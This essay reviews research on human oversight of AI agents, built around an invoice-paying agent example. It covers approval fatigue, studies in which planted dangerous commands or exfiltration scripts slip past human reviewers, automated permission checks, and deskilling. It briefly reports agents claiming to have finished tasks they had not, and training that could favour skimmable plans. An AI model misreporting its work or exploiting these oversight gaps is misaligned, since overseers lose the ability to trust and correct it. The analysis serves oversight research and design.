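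A better version would be: "Pay only into accounts that one of our staff has confirmed by telephone, using a number we had before the change. This is to stop anyone who has got into a supplier's e-mail from redirecting a payment." The first sentence closes the gap, but a patient thief could still get around it by sending a new telephone number a month before the new account number. The second sentence gives the agent a reason to distrust that telephone number too. Baum and colleagues call such reasons considerations, and say a good statement includes them along with purposes, boundaries and triggers for handing a case back to a person. A reason can't replace a firm limit, because the agent still has to apply it correctly.

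### How developers do this with coding agents

Software developers have had more practice than most people at instructing agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identifies four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The first two take place before the agent starts the task.

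People control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions that apply to many tasks. One developer described a file of basic project instructions as the most important asset and said it needed constant improvement. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did, which the researchers attribute partly to their relying on instructions for single tasks instead of standing ones.

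In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan for one task. The developer questions the plan and splits the work into small parts that are easy to test. One developer learned to do this because an agent left to work alone would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere.

Knowing how much to specify is the hard part. In one developer's example, a person asks for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the person wanted a setting for how long to stop there. Developers also had to explain things that seemed obvious to them, such as which programming language to use, and could not predict when explaining would take more effort than the agent saved.

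The developers rarely watched an agent live. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too small and quick to be worth watching. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. If correcting an agent takes that much work, it makes sense to put more effort into the plan.

They discussed later review more than any other form, but some reviewed the plan instead of the work, assuming the agent had followed the plan. One said that what the agent did in between didn't matter. The finance officer would make the same mistake by rereading the instructions and concluding that the payments must have been fine.

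Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most participants had generous computing budgets. The interviews show what experienced users do when they can afford it, but not which form of oversight prevents the most errors.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of these plans, but only 3% of permission requests for individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual requests. That would be good evidence for involving people early, but users could reject plans more often without paying more attention to them.

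A user may reject a whole plan because of one bad decision among many. Suppose users object to each decision 3% of the time, the same rate as for single requests, and a plan contains 16 independent decisions. The chance that they object to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published how many decisions a typical plan contains, but 16 is plausible.

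Plans may also be faulty more often than commands. The agent writes a plan when it knows least about what the user wants, whereas most individual approval requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If so, even a reviewer who caught every fault would reject a much larger share of plans than of commands.

Rejecting a plan disrupts little, too, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet, and the user may only want to add a detail. Refusing a command halfway through a task can leave the work unfinished. People who ask for plans may also have harder tasks or be more careful in general.

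Researchers could separate these explanations by planting equally serious faults in plans and in single requests, then counting how many people catch each kind. The existing figures show that people often use a plan, but seldom a permission request, to change what an agent is about to do, which is useful even if they read both with the same care.

### Can instructions count as oversight?

Baum and colleagues argue that an officer who writes instructions on Monday and doesn't look at a payment until Friday can still be exercising oversight. Their example is an AI secretary that handles a research leader's correspondence.

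The secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for the leader to check one by one, and the harm may lie in a pattern of decisions. The secretary has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a full slot. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A leader who approved the refusals one at a time might have agreed to all of them.

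Recognising the pattern as wrong requires a standard, in this case the leader's commitment to teaching, and the agent needs that standard before it acts. According to Baum and colleagues, the leader has real control if changing the standard would change the agent's behaviour. The officer can test this on a copy of the accounts by raising the minimum balance from €40,000 to €60,000. If the agent doesn't postpone any payments when money is short, the instruction has no effect on its behaviour.

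They attach a strict form of responsibility to this role. The person must explain and justify any harm of the kind their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. The person need not accept blame if they have a good answer. After a theft that no reasonable officer would have expected, the finance officer would still owe the real supplier an explanation.

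Nobody can foresee every case, and Baum and colleagues think no list of rules could be complete, because a new fact can reverse what a rule recommends. For example, the secretary may decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. They therefore ask only for a statement that is explicit and easy to revise. The person repeatedly inspects what the agent did and corrects whatever the statement missed. In the meantime, the agent passes unusual cases to a person.

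This reply works better for some harms than for others. A revision prevents a second theft but doesn't recover the €9,200 lost in the first, and an agent passes on an unusual case only if it recognises it as one. Learning from mistakes is reasonable when the company can afford each mistake, which is a good reason to include a budget.

Baum and colleagues also worry that written instructions and regular reviews can create an illusion of control, since a company could file the documents and never read the logs. They admit that their proposals would only make such a pretence easier to spot. They argue that if a high-risk system needs this kind of oversight but can't reliably follow instructions, or keeps records that nobody can realistically check, the company should wait to use it until those problems are fixed.

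They believe setting goals and limits in advance is compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but they present it as an addition to monitoring and override. That seems the safer reading, since the article requires a way to stop the system, and instructions alone would not provide one.

### What the officer can state, enforce and check

Some goals are easy to state clearly, such as paying on the last day that avoids a late fee. Staying on good terms with suppliers is just as important, but the officer might only recognise a breach on seeing one. So it would be better for the officer to approve each draft of a letter to an unhappy supplier.

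The officer also needs to enforce the limits somewhere the agent can't change them, such as through a daily cap at the bank. Claude Code has "hard denies", which are kinds of action that its automated check should never allow, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To take such an action, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

Even an enforced rule can be far broader than it looks. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores such rules. The officer could make a similar mistake by letting the agent upload any file to the bank, if the bank treats some files as payment orders.

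Finally, the officer has to be able to check the results without relying on the agent's report. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents said they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. For payments, the bank statement is an independent record, but the officer has to compare its account numbers with a list that the agent can't edit.

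## Whether people who approve actions catch the bad ones

Approval protects the company only if the officer notices what is wrong with a payment and refuses it. Supporters of approval generally assume that a competent reviewer will do so. Critics reply that after enough harmless requests, people agree without reading, a decline in attention they call approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless, because a good reviewer will also approve most requests if most are harmless. This applies to the 97% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code, which critics, including Anthropic, often cite. Suppose 3 of the month's 600 payments are bad. An officer who catches all three and refuses nothing else approves 99.5% of payments, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. An officer who refuses 18 honest payments and lets all the bad ones through approves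 97%, despite doing worse than both.

To tell these officers apart, a researcher has to know which requests are bad, then measure what share of the bad requests and what share of the good ones the officers refuse. The second share matters because anyone can catch every theft by refusing every payment.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. They planted a different conflict in each descent that should have made the pilot refuse the automation's proposal or step in.

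Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong. It may break another rule or limit on the flight, or be impossible, like an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way. They also varied the time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

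Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially when short of time. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. A controller moves a flight to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the change in the flight computer. On some aircraft, the computer then deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, so the old limits would no longer apply. But the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. The pilot has no obvious reason to check the altitudes, because the runway changed as requested.

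Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the displays for what they expect to see, so they can miss an unexpected deletion. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

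Making consent more convenient also left pilots knowing less about the current state of the aircraft. When a system loaded instructions into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less likely to notice that an order to descend would make the aircraft climb, and some responded to the climb by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

Detection did not improve steadily with experience, either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests they had forgotten part of their training but had not yet gained enough experience in service to make up for it. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Pilots who distrust the automation may still not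 know where to look for its mistakes.

Fatigue from too many requests probably doesn't explain these results, since the pilots flew only eight descents. They were also professionals with good reason to take the task seriously. Because every descent contained a conflict, they had more reason to be suspicious than on an ordinary flight, where they might miss even more.

The finance officer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the agent asks to correct the spelling of a supplier's name, and the officer agrees. The software does this by creating a new supplier record, without the payment hold that a colleague had placed on the old one during a dispute. The next payment goes out, even though the officer read the request carefully and agreed only to a harmless correction.

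### How much a better display helps

If people miss bad requests because the screen doesn't show what they need, a better screen should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with their four approval displays, giving each one to 20 unpaid volunteers. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which were harmless and six of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
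|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People with the fullest displays also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may be because they were more suspicious in general. That can't explain all of it, because refusals rose by 31 percentage points for bad requests but by only 6 for harmless ones between the top and bottom rows.

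Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising the same facts is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and between cases, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the facts cut bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, people let through 7 of 30 with each display.

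Participants also found the fuller displays more demanding, giving them workload scores of 43 and 44, compared with 27 for the short description. The extra effort matters little over 12 requests, but people who had to read a demanding display all day might start skimming it sooner than they would a simple one.

### When only a few requests are bad

Half of the requests in this study were bad, so its percentages can't simply be applied to a job where almost none are. If the finance officer used the best display and performed exactly as the volunteers did, the officer would catch an average of two of the three bad payments in 600, and perhaps all three in some months. But the officer would also refuse about 85 of the 597 honest payments, so roughly 37 out of every 38 refusals would be mistakes.

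After a few weeks of apologising to suppliers, any officer would start refusing fewer payments, and would then approve more of the bad ones too.

Rarity also changes what people expect to find. A volunteer who has just seen two violations in four requests has good reason to look for another in the next request. An officer who reads 199 honest payments before reaching a bad one has found each time that reading made no difference. Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

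The rarity of bad requests and the fatigue of reviewing many requests are different problems, although they usually occur together. Six hundred requests a month could tire an officer even if half of them were thefts. An officer who gets only one request a day might stop reading them after a year in which all of them were honest. Sending fewer requests would reduce the fatigue, but the officer would still expect the next one to be harmless.

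### One dangerous command in a session

In an experiment closer to ordinary work, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. They used a coding agent and approved its actions as usual. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

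The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An AI model that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The model's performance did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports how often the check and the tester disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

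| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. If the company had blocked every command that either the check or a tester refused, it would have caught 943, compared with 937 using the check alone. People might do much better if they saw only a few doubtful cases, but these testers had to review every command.

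The 13.6% rate may not apply to people in general. Anthropic sells the agent and published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most individual users and teams. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a deleted folder, and they could reasonably assume that whoever set up the test environment had made it safe. They may also have wanted to finish. A developer working on their own code would probably read more carefully.

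The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers were working outside their own projects throughout. It fits approval fatigue, but it could also come from differences in who saw the dangerous command late. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so if the command could appear at any point, the late ones may have gone disproportionately to testers who had read little from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the command's position, or whether the same kinds of tester saw early and late ones.

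Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. This avoids teaching testers to expect danger, but it means the experiment can't show whether a few careful testers catch nearly all dangerous commands or every tester catches a small share of them.

The comparison with the automated check is incomplete because Anthropic gives no figures from this experiment for harmless commands that the check blocked or the testers refused. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% also applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested an earlier version of the check in April and, according to Yan, found that automated permission systems missed some harmful actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. The software developer Simon Willison points out that even on Anthropic's figures, 11% of the dangerous commands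 would still have gone through.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Other people have done far better than Anthropic's testers. In Yan's simulated day, the 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action let through 40.3% of those that went beyond the user's request. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Without that action, they let through 32%.

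scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them.

| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
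| Hossain and colleagues, facts organised around the effect | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One request per session | 14% |

The lowest figure comes from the only test in which bad requests were rare. Rarity may have made people careless, but the tests also differ in who took part, what participants had at stake and how hard the bad requests were to recognise.

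The gap does not seem to be explained by how hard the commands were to recognise. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of its planted commands, which it describes as clearly dangerous. The players knew they were looking for threats, whereas the testers thought they were doing a coding task. Most people can probably recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, but at work they are usually trying to get something else done.

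Like the pilots, the game's players had trouble with automation that does more than it seems to. The threat they missed most often was a harmless-sounding command, "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The stored script sent data to an outside address. The game displayed the script just above the request, yet players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed 52.5% of the threats behind familiar script names, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

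Players also refused many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step. Only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. These were short games with volunteers under artificial time pressure, so the comparison between kinds of threat is more useful than the overall rate.

### Harm in real sessions

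Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live company database counting as 7, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved the actions, and in 2.4% of those with the automated check.

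These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flagged. Anthropic's figures could occur even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 of the sessions with human approval, including the ten harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 420 of the sessions with the automated check, because those run longer or do more unusual things, ten harmful sessions would make up only 2.4%.

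The users also chose their own mode. A careful developer might use the automated check for experiments but approve each action personally when working on a live database. Serious harm is mostly possible in live work, so human approval would look dangerous because careful people use it for riskier tasks. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions personally for high-stakes changes to live systems. The bias could also make human approval look safer than it is, if people who approve by hand are more cautious in everything they do.

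### What developers do with their own requests

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or connected tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

Developers who check the agent's code carefully can still be careless about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But developers who inspected the exact changes to each file were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, perhaps because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

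Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported approving actions less carefully than others, for six of the seven types. Training on the risks may therefore do little on its own, though these results don't establish that awareness makes people careless.

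These are people's own accounts, so we can't tell from them how many bad actions people approved. Someone who skims a request to look up a web page may be using their attention sensibly. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review. This is more worrying because requests may get the least attention where the agent has the most freedom.

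Others stop answering requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them do so. The researchers, who also built the YoloFS system for staging an agent's changes, found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically. In 31, including six of those 80, the person saw a request that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains.

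The reports came from places such as software forums, social media and a national database of security flaws. People are unlikely to post there about a bad request that they caught and refused, so the reports can't show how often approval fails. They do show two ways it fails, which need different remedies. Clearer requests could have helped in the 31 cases, but not when requests were switched off. Zhong and colleagues think people switch requests off because they get too many uninformative ones.

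### An experiment in ordinary work

A better test would last for months and take place in people's own jobs, where mistakes have consequences for them. Developers or finance staff would agree at the start that some requests would be tests, much as employees at many companies know their employer sends fake phishing emails. The software would occasionally insert a request for a harmful action at random. If the person approved it, the software would record the miss without carrying out the action.

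The researchers would assign people at random to approve every action, to approve only risky ones, to rely on an automated check, or to combine the check with approval of doubtful cases. They would insert tests the system's designers had not seen, including some where an ordinary request does more than its name suggests. They would also count the harmless actions that people and the check blocked, and measure the time all this took.

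To separate fatigue from rarity, the researchers would have to vary them independently. Some people would get ten requests a day and others a hundred. Within each group, one request in 50 would be a test for some people and one in 500 for others. The tests can't be too frequent, because a person who catches one every morning will start looking for them. (A company might want exactly that, and keep the tests going permanently.)

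Estimating a catch rate takes a manageable number of tests. About 400, each given to a different person, are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. If one request in 200 is a test, that means 80,000 requests, or 200 per person. Comparing actual harm takes far more data. If one session in 1,000 normally ends in serious harm, researchers would need roughly 47,000 sessions in each group for a good chance of detecting a method that halves that rate. Only a large supplier has that many sessions, so outside researchers would need such a supplier's cooperation and the right to publish whatever they found.

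If people with ten requests a day caught most of the tests and people with a hundred caught few, the officer should keep approval but use it for far fewer payments. If both groups caught the tests when they were common and missed them when they were rare, sending fewer requests would help only if the remaining ones were much more likely to be bad, so the company would need a reliable way to choose which payments the officer sees.

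## Whether people can take over after standing by

Suppose the invoice agent works well for two years, then breaks down on the last working day of March with 140 invoices due. The officer last matched an invoice to a delivery record eighteen months ago, and doesn't know which of the 140 the agent has already sent to the bank. The officer, who only had to judge the agent's work when approving payments, now has to do that work in a hurry.

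People who stand by while a machine works lose track of what it is doing, and over time they lose the skill to do the job themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People can lose awareness within minutes, but they regain it once they have caught up. Skill fades over months or years and takes practice to restore. Most experiments last a few hours, so they provide much more evidence about awareness than about skill.

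### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in power stations, chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which may be the hardest part of the job. They must also take over when the automation fails, although it has removed the daily practice that used to prepare them.

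An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments. A beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the temperature swings around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job needs more skill than normal operation does.

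Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once can't do that. The automation may even have hidden the trouble, for instance by compensating for a slow leak until it could no longer keep the readings normal.

Watching the automation more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

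People learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The finance officer paid invoices for years before the agent was introduced, but someone who takes over the post next year may never have paid one.

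The short paper *Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much worse takeovers become. Its argument applies less to unreliable systems, because operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### When the automation fails in an experiment

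In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much control people kept, and then the system failed. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving the results.

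A later meta-analysis expressed these results as rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A negative value means that the measure tended to fall as automation increased. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and awareness. The degree of automation had no clear effect on how much work people felt they were doing.

The 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Overall, more automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

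| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages show how consistently the results moved in one direction, but not how far, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that people performed 34% worse. The workload result could be due to chance, and in two of the twelve experiments people reported more work with more automation. The result for awareness only just passed the usual statistical test.

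In the meta-analysis, the loss was sharpest where automation went from only analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin.

One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), places the loss at a slightly later stage of automation. In the study, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended what to do, or one that carried out the whole repair procedure once the student confirmed it. Only students who had used the last of these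 had trouble returning to manual work, since the other aids still left students to carry out the repairs.

The aid that caused the trouble needed a person's approval every time. Approval keeps the decision with a person but gives them no practice in the work behind it, so an officer who approves every payment may likewise lose the ability to prepare one.

### Crews in a nuclear control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. In another, the degree of automation had no clear effect on air traffic controllers on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but see little evidence for it in complex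 work.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Automated aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. But these pilots were following bad advice from automation that was still running, whereas the officer in March has no agent at all.

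In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

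Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed to close while the computer system that helped the crews with their procedures kept working, so this wasn't a test of what happens when the automation fails. A working aid may well make a broken valve easier to deal with. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be a bank rejecting a payment while the agent helps to find out why, which is much easier than doing without the agent.

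They also question how the experiment measured awareness. The crews judged which plant readings were important, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference after the failure. It also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the other half of the trade-off. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because performance had not changed.

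The objection about the valve seems the strongest, although the line between automation and equipment isn't always clear. MCAS on the 737 MAX responded as designed to a false sensor reading, and the pilots still had to cope with the result. Together, the objections make the experiment a poor refutation of the lumberjack effect, but they aren't evidence that the effect occurs among experts. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question remains open for complex work.

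Another nuclear plant experiment came closer to the predicted pattern. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared three levels of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but lowered awareness.

Crews might do better than students for several reasons. Students usually learn the task and the automation shortly before the test, while licensed operators have years of experience and practise emergencies in simulators. Operators also learn when their automation is likely to fail, whereas failures in laboratory experiments often come at random. They also work in crews, where one operator may notice what another has missed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, argues for studying how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure.

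If nuclear crews do cope well, it may be because their employers already pay for the training that Bainbridge recommended. A finance officer who works alone and never practises is probably more like the students.

### Drivers who have to take back the wheel

Most drivers have a lot of practice at driving but little at taking over from a machine. Some automated cars let them read or watch a film on certain roads, as long as they take control when prompted. These drivers therefore show what happens when people still know how to drive but have lost track of what is happening on the road.

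Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies. Drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. A car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres in that time. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing something else that took their eyes off the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the request came as a sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over during the experiment.

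The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so some people needed far longer than the average. When there was no emergency, drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control.

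A driver who takes over quickly may still not have good control. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. A researcher who measures only the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel misses most of that period. Drivers in a simulator also know they are in an experiment and may expect a request to take over, unlike someone whose car has driven the same commute without trouble for a year.

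The finance officer faces a slower version of the same problem. Logging in to the bank takes a minute, but finding out which of the 140 payments have already gone out may take all morning.

### What each side needs from the other

A simple way to keep people involved is to automate less. Slides from a 2021 talk, published by the US National Academies, recommend supporting diagnosis instead of automating decisions. According to the slides, this reduces the harm from failures but also the benefits of automation.

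Other researchers think that choosing between levels of automation is a mistake. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report on cockpit automation in which several airlines began with strict definitions of levels and later abandoned them. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, and these can't be ranked from less to more automation. The airlines eventually let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

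Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), so a design can have high levels of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. Similarly, the company could give the officer a button that holds a single payment without taking work away from the agent.

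In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) start from how a person and a machine depend on each other. They divide the work into small parts and ask who can do each part alone, who can do it only unreliably, and who could help. The designer then works out what each side must be able to see, predict and direct in the other.

The invoice agent can match most invoices to orders alone, but the officer may catch some of its mistakes. It can't confirm a changed account number unless somebody rings the supplier. The officer can do every part of the work by hand, but not 600 times a month. Those dependencies lead to requirements such as these:

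| | What the officer needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the officer |
|---|---|---|
| See | Which payments have gone, which are half finished, and where each account number came from | Whether the officer is at work, and which invoices the officer is already handling |
| Predict | Which payments will go out this week if nobody intervenes | How long an answer is likely to take, so that it can send questions early enough |
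| Direct | A way to hold or correct one payment while the others continue | A way to request a telephone call to a supplier by a certain date |

The first row would help most on the day the agent breaks down, because with a current list of payments the officer could start on the unpaid ones at once. The company would have to keep the list outside the agent, or the officer might lose access to it in the same breakdown.

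The labels "approval" and "level 5" would not have shown the designer that such a list was needed. But the method doesn't predict how well people will take over, so the company would still have to test that. Seeing the agent's work clearly also doesn't give the officer any practice in doing it.

Visibility may also help less with agents than with simpler machines. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that operators benefited from seeing what automation was doing when it controlled individual components of a plant. They could not reproduce the benefit with automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. The invoice agent is more like the second kind.

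### Whether AI agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave the thinking to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting mistakes, so they become worse at checking the agent. People who start using agents while still learning a job may never develop those skills.

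They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer uses approvals as a sign of success when training an agent, a tired user's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. Even if the developer doesn't intend it, training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage more careless approvals.

Researchers have repeatedly found that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, and interviews show that experienced developers take shortcuts when they check an agent's work. These findings are solid evidence that people oversee machines badly, but people may have been bad at it from the start. To show that overseeing reduces people's ability, researchers have to measure that ability before and after.

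The closest measurement of whether people can take over comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, so they measured the skill that matters in a takeover, which is how well people work without the machine's help. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no randomised comparison group, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

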